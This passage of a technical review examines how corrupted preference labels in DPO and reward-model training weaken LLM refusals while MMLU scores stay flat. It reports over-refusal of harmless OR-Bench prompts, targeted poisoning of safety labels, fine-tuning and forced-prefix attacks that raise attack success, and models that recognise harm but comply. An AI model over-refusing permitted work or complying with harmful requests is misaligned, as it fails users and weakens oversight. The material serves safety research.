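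| Flip rate | UltraFeedback ranking accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden ranking accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Ranking accuracy falls steadily on both datasets, but win rates don't fall with it consistently. On HH_Golden, the model trained with 10% of the labels flipped ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly, yet it wrote worse answers than its SFT version about two times in three. On UltraFeedback, with 40% of the labels flipped, the model ranked pairs barely better than chance, but the judge still preferred its answers 64% of the time. A model can apparently learn which of two answers is better without learning to write better answers, and the reverse can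 also happen.

Xu and colleagues describe the decline in DPO's win rates as rapid. That fits HH_Golden, but on UltraFeedback the win rate partly recovers when 30% of the labels are flipped. They suggest that HH_Golden is fragile because its preferred and rejected answers come from clearly different distributions. In the earlier T5 experiments, both answers in a pair came from the same SFT model, which may explain why flipping 10% of the labels did much less damage there than on HH_Golden.

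The main results can't show whether the content-dependent flips are to blame, because they include no random flips at the same rates for comparison. The larger models don't settle the matter either. When the flip rate on UltraFeedback rose from 20% to 40%, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62.9% to 56.1%, and that of Mistral 7B fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. A flip rate below 30% doesn't guarantee mild damage, since Mistral's answers were already losing to those of its SFT version at 20%, a rate at which the T5 models were still improving.

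### A few errors in the wrong place

Which labels are flipped can matter more than how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs with a small share of the labels flipped, then measured how often each model picked the better answer in safety comparisons and in ordinary chat comparisons.

Flipping 5% of the labels lowered the larger reward model's safety accuracy from 95% to 75% when the flips fell on pairs with a strong safety signal, but its chat accuracy stayed at around 90%. The same number of random flips left safety accuracy at 94% and lowered chat accuracy from 89% to 85%. A general quality check would therefore have detected the random flips but missed the more dangerous flips on safety pairs.

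Safety labels can be corrupted by accident. Suppose one group of raters handles all the dangerous requests and misreads its instructions, while every other group labels correctly. If those requests make up 5% of the dataset, overall agreement with experts falls by at most five percentage points, even if every safety label is wrong. Disagreement between raters in ordinary data is already several times larger.

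Shi and colleagues tested reward models but did not measure how language models trained with them behave. The damage may not carry over fully, since a language model's answers also depend on its starting point and on how much training changes it. But a reward model that scores harmful answers above refusals will reward the language model whenever it complies with a harmful request, even if the reward model's chat accuracy is high.

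### Over-refusal, truthfulness and style

A model that refuses too much can also have a low attack success rate. Liu and colleagues tested for over-refusal on Llama 3.2 3B with OR-Bench, which includes harmless questions that look risky. All the preference-trained models refused many of these questions. CompassDPO refused more than ordinary DPO, and Dr.DPO refused more still. These models were trained without added flips, so the test does not show how corrupted labels affect over-refusal. But it suggests that models trained with the noise-tolerant methods may have low attack success rates partly because they refuse more requests of every kind.

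Poor preferences led to little or no gain in truthfulness, similar to the pattern for safety in the Pythia experiment. In the Tülu 2 comparison, the Arena votes barely raised the truthfulness score, while the other four datasets listed there clearly raised it. A team that looked only for a drop from the SFT model would have found no problem with truthfulness in either Arena run.

Style is harder to isolate, because a win rate combines tone, length, helpfulness and correctness in a single judgement. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on helpfulness preferences, again without added flips. Ordinary DPO raised the model's helpfulness win rate from 22% to 78%, but its score on MT-Bench, a judged test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 3.69 to 3.28. Two measures of answer quality can therefore move in opposite directions even without added flips, so we can't tell from a lower win rate after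 training on flipped labels which quality of the answers has changed.

### Safety training that survived

Later preference training does not always erode safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied models that use simulated tools to carry out tasks. Most requests in the benchmark, ToolEmu, are legitimate but risky, so refusing is often the wrong response.

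In one task, the agent is told to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but isn't given the new dose. Before the added safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing medication order. After the training, it asked the user for the dose. All four models in the main experiment had already received safety training from their developers, but they still tended to act at the first opportunity.

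Plaut trained each model with DPO on safety preferences, then trained it again on helpfulness preferences. He measured how much of the safety gain remained with

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety}(S\!\to\!H)-\text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S)-\text{safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ is a model trained only on safety, $H$ is one trained only on helpfulness, and $S\!\to\!H$ is one trained on safety first and helpfulness second. On ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3, suppose the helpfulness-only model scores 1.5, the safety-only model 2.5 and the twice-trained model 2.34. Persistence is then 0.84.

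This was also the actual average at both settings of $\beta$ that Plaut tried, and individual results ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, helpfulness gains almost vanished, with average persistence of 0.11 and 0.04. Plaut points out that the KL penalty can't explain why safety lasted, because the first round of training had the same penalty and changed the models much more.

Plaut acknowledges that the study covers only one benchmark and four fairly small models, and that all training used LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. He also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case almost anything would have survived it.

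Even if the result holds, it may not conflict with the experiments on flipped labels. In Plaut's training data, the helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated with the safety scores ($R^2=0.01$), so the helpfulness preferences did not consistently favor unsafe actions. Flipped safety labels directly reward unsafe answers, and the Arena votes may have done so too.

The kind of safety may also matter. Plaut cites several chat studies in which further training weakened refusals, sometimes even when the new data were harmless. Asking for a missing dose is compatible with being helpful, but refusing a request usually isn't. Still, across all the training runs in his experiments, a gain in either safety or helpfulness usually came with a loss in the other.

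The strength and direction of the corrupted signal could account for much of the remaining difference. If fewer than half of the safety labels are flipped at random, training still favors the safer answer on average. A model that already refuses reliably might then lose little, while a model like Pythia-2.8B fails to learn much. If most of the safety labels are reversed, training favors compliance, and the model could lose existing refusals even when the rest of the dataset is clean. Testing random flips and mostly reversed labels on a model with working refusals would test this explanation.

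## Why do stored knowledge and its test score survive the update?

Four mechanisms keep an MMLU score steady when the preference signal is bad. Random label errors partly cancel. Preference training usually changes the model only a little, and which answer is preferred in a training pair rarely depends on facts the exam tests. A small update can disturb the parts of the computation that refusals depend on while leaving factual recall intact. Finally, many evaluation tools score multiple-choice questions in a way that ignores most changes in how the model writes, so the score can stay steady even when written answers get worse.

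### Random label errors cancel

Suppose many raters label the burglary pair, and each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Let $m$ be the DPO margin in favour of the answer that is truly better, here the refusal:

$$m=\beta\,[\log\rho(y_{\text{good}})-\log\rho(y_{\text{bad}})]$$

A correct label gives the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, and a flipped label gives $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The expected loss is therefore

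$$L(m)=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of the correct-label term is $\sigma(m)-1$, and that of the flipped-label term is $\sigma(m)$. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

$$L'(m)=(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma(m)-1)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)=\sigma(m)-(1-\varepsilon)$$

Training moves against the slope, so it raises the margin while $\sigma(m)$ is below $1-\varepsilon$ and lowers it when $\sigma(m)$ is above. The push vanishes where the two are equal, at

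$$m^*=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same slope with the sign reversed. There, the slope is the weight a pair gets in conservative DPO, a variant that builds an assumed flip rate into the loss.

The table shows the result for several flip rates. Its last column uses $\beta=0.5$, as in the earlier example, and compares the odds of the refusal over the lock-forcing answer with the same odds under the reference model.

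| Flip rate | Slope at the first step | Best margin $m^*$ | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | no upper limit | no upper limit |
| 10% | −0.4 | 2.20 | 81 times higher |
| 30% | −0.2 | 0.85 | 5.4 times higher |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | none |
| 90% | +0.4 | −2.20 | 81 times lower |
| 100% | +0.5 | no lower limit | no lower limit |

Random label noise keeps the model close to the reference model. At a flip rate of 30%, the labels support a much smaller shift away from it than at 10%.

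Full inversion has no such limit. The first training step is exactly as large as with clean data but in the opposite direction, and the margin can keep falling indefinitely. Cancellation therefore can't explain why MMLU stayed flat after DPO on the Chatbot Arena votes, which consistently pushed the model toward less safe behavior.

The loss function can't reveal an inversion either. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* estimates how reliable each label is, and reversing every label and every reliability estimate together leaves its loss unchanged. The method chooses between these two solutions by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which amounts to assuming that most labels are right. If most were wrong, it would tend to assign low reliability to the few correct ones.

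The best margin stays positive for any flip rate below one half, so the model can still learn which answer is better. Im and Li (2025) prove in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that, when the preferences are easy to tell apart and the dataset is large, the share of new pairs that the model misranks stays near zero until the flip rate comes close to 50%. At exactly 50%, the expected share is one half. The required gap between the flip rate and 50% shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, so going from 100 pairs to 10,000 narrows it about sevenfold.

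Their proof covers only early training, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, as it is in practice. It also reduces each answer to a single token and assumes that the prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation. Real answers are much longer, which may be one reason Xu and colleagues found that win rates fell steeply even while ranking accuracy stayed high.

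Training also needs more data when labels are noisy. Chowdhury and colleagues show, for a simplified model and a known flip rate $\varepsilon$, that a version of DPO that corrects for noise needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO on clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

They also trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier. With clean labels, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.99. With flipped labels, the score was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onwards. The model still wrote mostly positive reviews, as a small positive $m^*$ of 0.41 would suggest, but its score was far less steady during training than the formula implies.

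### Why single flips still move the model

The formula describes an average over many labels for the same pair. A real dataset usually contains each pair once, with one label, so no other label offsets a mistake. If the model can tell the pairs apart, it can lower its loss by memorising every label, right or wrong, and the margin for a flipped pair then keeps growing in the wrong direction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes how margins grow during training, so that a fixed threshold for suspicious labels would flag more and more of them.

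Ordinary runs probably stop before much of this happens. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports DPO runs on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with the HH-RLHF data. Before overfitting, training rarely changed which answer in a pair the model gave the higher probability. The loss fell mainly because training widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

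As with the T5 models trained on pure noise, flips that cancel out over the whole dataset don't cancel out in every training step. With half of all labels flipped and 16 pairs per step, correct and flipped labels split evenly in only about one step in five. In the other steps, the majority pushes the model toward either the correct or the flipped labels, and these pushes don't necessarily undo each other.

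A model can also change while its margin stays at zero. If training makes both answers half as likely, $\log\rho$ falls equally for both and the margin stays at zero, but the lost probability goes to other text. Cancellation therefore limits how strongly a model learns a preference, but it puts no firm limit on how far the model drifts.

### Small updates and few exam facts

The KL penalty is the obvious candidate for such a limit, but it allows larger changes than one might expect. In DPO, the best margin corresponds to a change of $m^*/\beta$ in the log-odds. At a flip rate of 30%, this raises the odds 5.4-fold when $\beta$ is 0.5 and nearly 4,800-fold when $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting. Reaching the second target would require a large change in the model. In practice, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, training ends far from the theoretical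 optimum. Short runs and low learning rates seem to account for much of the limited change that is usually attributed to the penalty.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, provide the clearest evidence that the size of the update matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training, each on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They trained all the weights in one set of runs and only LoRA's added parameters in the other. They tested the models on harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers.

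| Starting model | MMLU before | MMLU, all weights | MMLU, LoRA | Attack success before | Attack success, all weights | Attack success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 68.6 | 55.0 | 68.2 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 66.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.1 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |

Training all the weights took only about 25 update steps, yet it lowered the three models' MMLU scores by 14 to 16 points. So a large enough update lowers knowledge scores even when the data are harmless. Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild, which is fair only in comparison with the collapse in safety. Qwen2.5-7B lost less, between 3 and 5 points.

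Restricting the update with LoRA protected knowledge much better than it protected refusals. MMLU scores changed by at most about two points and mostly rose, while the attack success rate of the two models with extra safety training climbed from zero to 24.5% and 11.0%. After 5,000 examples, the most heavily safety-trained Llama model scored 63.2 on MMLU, compared with 63.1 before, but its attack success rate had risen from zero to 31.2%.

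These runs used supervised fine-tuning on clean data, so they show what a given kind of update can do but don't test the effect of corrupted preferences. Developers usually run DPO at a much lower learning rate than the $5\times10^{-5}$ that Guo and colleagues used to train all the weights. The LoRA runs used an even higher rate, $2\times10^{-4}$, so the learning rate alone doesn't determine how much an update damages a model.

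The form of the DPO loss gives knowledge some extra protection. For each pair, the update follows the difference

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

where each gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes one answer more likely. Suppose two answers about vaccines state the same facts, and raters prefer the friendlier one. Training pushes the facts up in one answer and down in the other, so much of that push cancels, while the push on tone remains. A flipped label reverses the difference in tone, but the shared facts still cancel. The protection therefore holds for random flips and full inversion alike, whereas supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answer to subtract.

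This explanation fails when the two answers disagree about a fact. If one answer gives the right boiling point of ethanol and the other a wrong one, flipping the label directly rewards the error. But MMLU's subjects range from abstract algebra to world religions, while a typical preference dataset consists mostly of requests for advice, writing and code, so few of its pairs are likely to differ on a fact that the exam also tests. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap in the experiments on corrupted preferences, so the argument is plausible but unquantified.

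### Factual recall inside the model

Researchers have also compared the internal workings of models before and after post-training. Some of their evidence is correlational, meaning they read a signal from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Other evidence is causal, meaning they changed something inside the model and observed the effect. The difference matters because a signal can be easy to read without influencing the answer.

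Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a causal technique called activation patching to find where a model retrieves facts. They gave the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its hidden states. They then ran it on a false statement, with Seattle in place of Paris, and replaced the hidden state at one layer and token with the saved version. If the replacement pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that layer and token carried relevant knowledge.

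Repeating the replacement for every layer and token produced a map of where replacements had the most effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base model and its post-trained versions had correlations of at least 0.979 on all seven sets of facts, including one drawn from the fine-tuning data. Mistral 7B gave similar results. These correlations hide some differences, because Du and colleagues set the weaker half of each map to zero. Even so, individual points on two of the sets differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

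They also patched hidden states from one model into another. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had therefore added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

The models' internal representation of truth was just as stable. Du and colleagues computed a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions from the base and post-trained models were very similar, though this evidence is correlational. To test for a causal effect, they added the base model's direction to the Instruct model's hidden states to reverse its true-or-false answers. This worked about as well as using the Instruct model's own direction, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a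 complete reversal.

The results for refusal were different. They found a refusal direction in the same way, using harmful and harmless prompts. Removing it from the hidden states should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I can't".

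| Refusal direction taken from | Harmful prompts refused after removing it | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. Adding it to the SFT model raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 85%, but removing it changed nothing. Post-training thus builds a largely new mechanism for refusal, while it reuses the existing one for judging truth.

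A mechanism that is recent and largely separate from factual recall can plausibly change without affecting it. However, the comparison is between base models and models that have gone through SFT or full post-training, so it doesn't isolate the preference stage, and none of the models was trained on corrupted labels. Judging whether Paris is in France is also much simpler than answering a typical MMLU question.

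Du and colleagues cite earlier work on DPO that supports the same conclusion. In that study, DPO reduced toxic output without removing the internal vectors that promote it, because the model learned to bypass them. If training on correct preferences leaves unwanted abilities in place, it would be odd for training on flipped ones to delete useful knowledge.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

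Much of safety training changes only how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma base models with their safety-trained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was far higher at the first few tokens than later. This result is correlational, but they also tested the effect of the opening directly.

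Forcing the Llama 2 7B base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate for the Gemma 7B base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had received any safety training. Forcing the safety-trained models to start with part of a harmful answer raised attack success from near zero to above 50% as the forced opening got longer.

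A few tokens decide between refusal and compliance, and changing them incurs only a small KL penalty. Suppose a model opens its answer to harmful prompts with a refusal 95% of the time, and training lowers this to 5% without changing how the model continues after either opening. The KL divergence for each harmful prompt is $0.9\ln 19$, or about 2.65. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.27. If a corrupted reward model scores compliance 1.5 points above refusal, the same change raises the average reward on harmful prompts by 1.35, five times the penalty. If only one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the KL divergence averaged over all prompts rises by less than 0.03, so a team monitoring that average would see almost no change.

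A fine-tuning attack can quickly change the opening of a model's responses. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two update steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest on the first few tokens, where the model's output also changed most. Because all the training data were harmful, this attack is closer to fully inverting the safety labels than to flipping them at random.

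Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, suggest why safety training has little effect on ordinary questions. They built an artificial language whose inputs each combine a task with an object, since "design" is harmless with a bicycle but dangerous with a bomb. They trained small transformers on it with three safety methods, including DPO. All three made small changes to the model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. These changes moved unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a layer maps to zero, and barely affected safe inputs.

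On this account, the changed layers would barely affect an exam question, because it is a safe input. Jain and colleagues found a similar separation of safe and unsafe prompts in Llama 2 and Llama 3. That evidence is only correlational, since the separation is a pattern in the models' hidden states. The toy language also has no equivalent of thousands of stored facts.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

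A model can recognise a dangerous request and still comply, because recognition and refusal are partly separate steps. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, calls the link between them routing. He reports that a simple classifier could identify politically sensitive prompts from the hidden states of four models with 94 to 99% accuracy. Yet this information didn't determine how the models answered in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda 94% of the time, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers 88% of the time.

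Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning breaks the link between recognizing harm and refusing, but leaves the recognition intact. They decoded the hidden states at each layer as if that layer were the last, a correlational method known as the logit lens. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and went higher.

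In a causal test, copying the hidden state after the final layer from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. That state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should restore nearly everything wherever the damage lies. Copying states from earlier layers restored less. This result is more informative because it suggests that the later layers of the damaged model overrode a safe signal from earlier layers.

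Their repair experiments are stronger evidence. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning. Without any training, forcing the answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the most heavily safety-trained Llama model. A fixed phrase can't supply missing knowledge about what is harmful, so the model must still have had that knowledge.

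Researchers disagree about where refusal is located in a model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP weights, most strongly with those in layers 8 to 11, near the middle of the network. Copying more layers sometimes reduced refusals of malicious prompts. These results needn't contradict Guo and colleagues, since the layers that can add refusal to a base model may differ from those where later training disrupts it.

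*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) suggests how the two could fit together. It studied Sarvam-30B, a multilingual model that sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks, and found a direction for harm in the middle layers that was nearly the same across languages. Steering the model along this direction changed whether it refused, so the link is causal. But the change that directly produced the refusal happened in later layers, along a different direction, and depended much more on the language.

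Layers where harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart can be poor places to control refusal. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), layer 7 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct separated the two kinds of prompt by about 2.5 standard deviations. Yet no intervention there passed both causal tests, which required removing refusals of harmful prompts and creating refusals of harmless ones. Layer 10 was the best place to intervene, so relying on the correlational measure alone would have led to the wrong layer.

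Changing a model's internal computation also doesn't always change its answers. Frank found single attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that helped trigger refusal in three models. Switching one off weakened the contributions of most of the later heads he tested. But when he switched off that head in Phi-4-mini, the model still refused all 30 prompts. Interfering with 26 heads lowered refusals to 18. In Gemma 2 2B, even a broad intervention lowered refusals only from 30 to 29.

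These results make it plausible that a small update can weaken refusals while leaving factual recall intact, although the refusal mechanism isn't equally fragile everywhere. The causal tests concern ordinary post-training or harmless fine-tuning. Nobody has yet repeated them on a model trained with flipped preference labels, so applying their results to that case is an inference.

### How multiple-choice scoring works

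A scorer can look for a letter in the model's written answer to an MMLU question. Many evaluation tools instead generate no text. They give the model the question and the four options, compare its scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and count the highest as its answer. They ignore the scores of all other tokens.

The table shows invented scores for two questions whose right answer is B. B has a clear lead in one and is nearly tied with C in the other.

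| Change to the scores | Clear lead (A, B, C, D) | Answer | Near-tie (A, B, C, D) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 5.0, 3.0, 1.0 | B | 2.0, 3.1, 3.0, 1.0 | B |
| All four fall by 4 | −2.0, 1.0, −1.0, −3.0 | B | −2.0, −0.9, −1.0, −3.0 | B |
| Only C rises by 0.2 | 2.0, 5.0, 3.2, 1.0 | B | 2.0, 3.1, 3.2, 1.0 | C |

Lowering the scores of all four answer letters equally does not change which letter scores highest, however large the drop. Preference training can easily cause such a drop, for instance by making the model more likely to open with a full sentence than with a bare letter. The answer can change only if the scores shift unevenly, and a small uneven shift changes it only when another letter scores close to the top one.

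Near-ties can also change in both directions, so the score can stay almost the same even when a fair number of answers change. If training changes the model's answers to 700 of the 14,042 questions, with 330 going from wrong to right, 300 from right to wrong and 70 from one wrong letter to another, the score rises by only 0.2 points.

The uniform shift matters if the model has to write its answer. On the question with the clear lead, suppose "The" is the only serious rival to the four letters, and training raises its score from 2.0 to 4.0. The chance that the model opens with "B" then falls from 80% to about 5%, and the chance that it opens with "The" rises to 94%. It may go on to write "The correct answer is B", but it may also hedge, refuse or use a format that the scorer can't read. Under letter scoring, B's share among the four letters stays at 83%.

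Letter scoring made sense for older models because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, some could only choose among fixed options, while early text generators such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Modern assistants write readable answers, but the letter scores don't always match them. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scores heavily misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models, especially on sensitive questions that a model was likely to refuse.

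That mismatch can hide damage from corrupted preferences. MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security. If bad labels taught a model to refuse such questions, users who asked them would get no answer, but letter scoring could still mark the model correct on all of them because it gives the model no chance to refuse.

Longer answers are even more vulnerable to small shifts. A GSM8K solution or a computer program may run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong step can ruin the result. If training added a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 200 tokens, about 18% of otherwise correct answers would fail. A shift that small would rarely change which of four letters the model ranks highest. This could help explain why the Tülu 2 models lost several points on coding after training on some of the preference datasets, while their MMLU scores hardly moved.

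## How far does the superficial alignment hypothesis explain the pattern?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and that later training only determines how it answers. If so, corrupted preference data can make a model's answers worse without damaging its knowledge, which could explain why its behavior changes while its benchmark scores barely move. The hypothesis fits the evidence on refusals well, but it explains benchmark scores less well, because they also depend on how the model answers.

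### A thousand examples, or three

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do during pretraining. They proposed that alignment, meaning all the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, only teaches the model which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. If alignment mostly teaches style, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough.

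"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 came from a collection of standard language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant.

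Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been through preference training. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 won the other 57% of its comparisons. They also measure which answers people preferred, not how many were correct.

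Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and chat models token by token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked, for each token, what the base model would have written next after the same text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were often style words such as "However", or parts of refusals and warnings. In one answer about dogs, the base model would also have written "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length.

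This comparison understates how differently the two models behave, because the base model always continued text that the chat model had begun. If 7.8% of tokens fall outside the base model's top three predictions, a 200-token answer contains about 16 such tokens, and a single early one can determine whether the model refuses a harmful request or complies.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get assistant behaviour without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question, containing a short description of the assistant's role and three example answers. GPT-4 scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on factuality and four other qualities, and ChatGPT scored safety.

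| Model | Factuality | Safety | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, plain prompt | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B base, plain prompt | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

Three examples can't contain the facts needed to answer hundreds of unrelated questions, so the base models must already have had most of what they needed. However, the judge may have rated some answers as accurate because they were polished, and Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require training.

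### Selecting the wrong behaviour

The text used in pretraining includes people who answer carefully, people who joke, people who refuse and people who explain how to break into houses. A base model can continue a prompt in any of these ways. One way to write this down is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $z$ a manner of answering. If the hypothesis is right, later training changes the weights $p(z\mid x)$ and leaves $p(y\mid x,z)$, what the model would write in each manner, nearly as it was. A swapped label on the burglary pair then gives more weight to the manner that explains the lock. The model knew about locks before, and it knows the same facts afterwards.

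The mathematics of the preference stage gives this reading some support. The exact solution to the penalised objective only reweights answers that the reference model could already have written, and a corrupted reward reweights them wrongly. But this is a loose constraint, since a language model gives almost every text some probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 1.5 above all the others ends up at 77%. The formula alone therefore can't rule out large changes, including changes to factual answers.

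Refusal is the behaviour that best fits the idea of selection. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. If refusal depends on a single choice, a modest amount of bad training could plausibly reverse it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, and they also connect this result to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

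The separation may not be complete, though. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that models kept refusing after losing the attention heads most critical for reasoning, whereas *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports a small but consistent conflict between the internal directions for good reasoning and for safety.

LIMA is an example of training data selecting the wrong behaviour by accident. Only 13 of its 1,000 training prompts involve toxic or malicious requests. Zhou and colleagues found that their model answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Llama 2 7B base model on the same data, and its share of harmful answers to harmful requests from the AdvBench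 benchmark rose from 66% to 84%. The examples apparently taught the model to help everyone, as a preference dataset that rewards compliance would.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues found a more extreme split between safety and knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a dataset that contained no harmful answers and was meant to shift the assistant's identity. The harmful-answer rate rose from 0% to 96%, while MMLU went from 46.5% to 46.6%. This was supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence about preference labels, but it is what one would expect if later training could change a behaviour without changing stored facts.

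### Later training can add more than style

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several linked facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

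$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so there is no point at which a model has simply learned the format and stops improving.

In one study, GPT-4o classified the mistakes that Llama 3 models made on GSM8K, to separate formatting errors from errors in reasoning and arithmetic. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full 7,500 examples.

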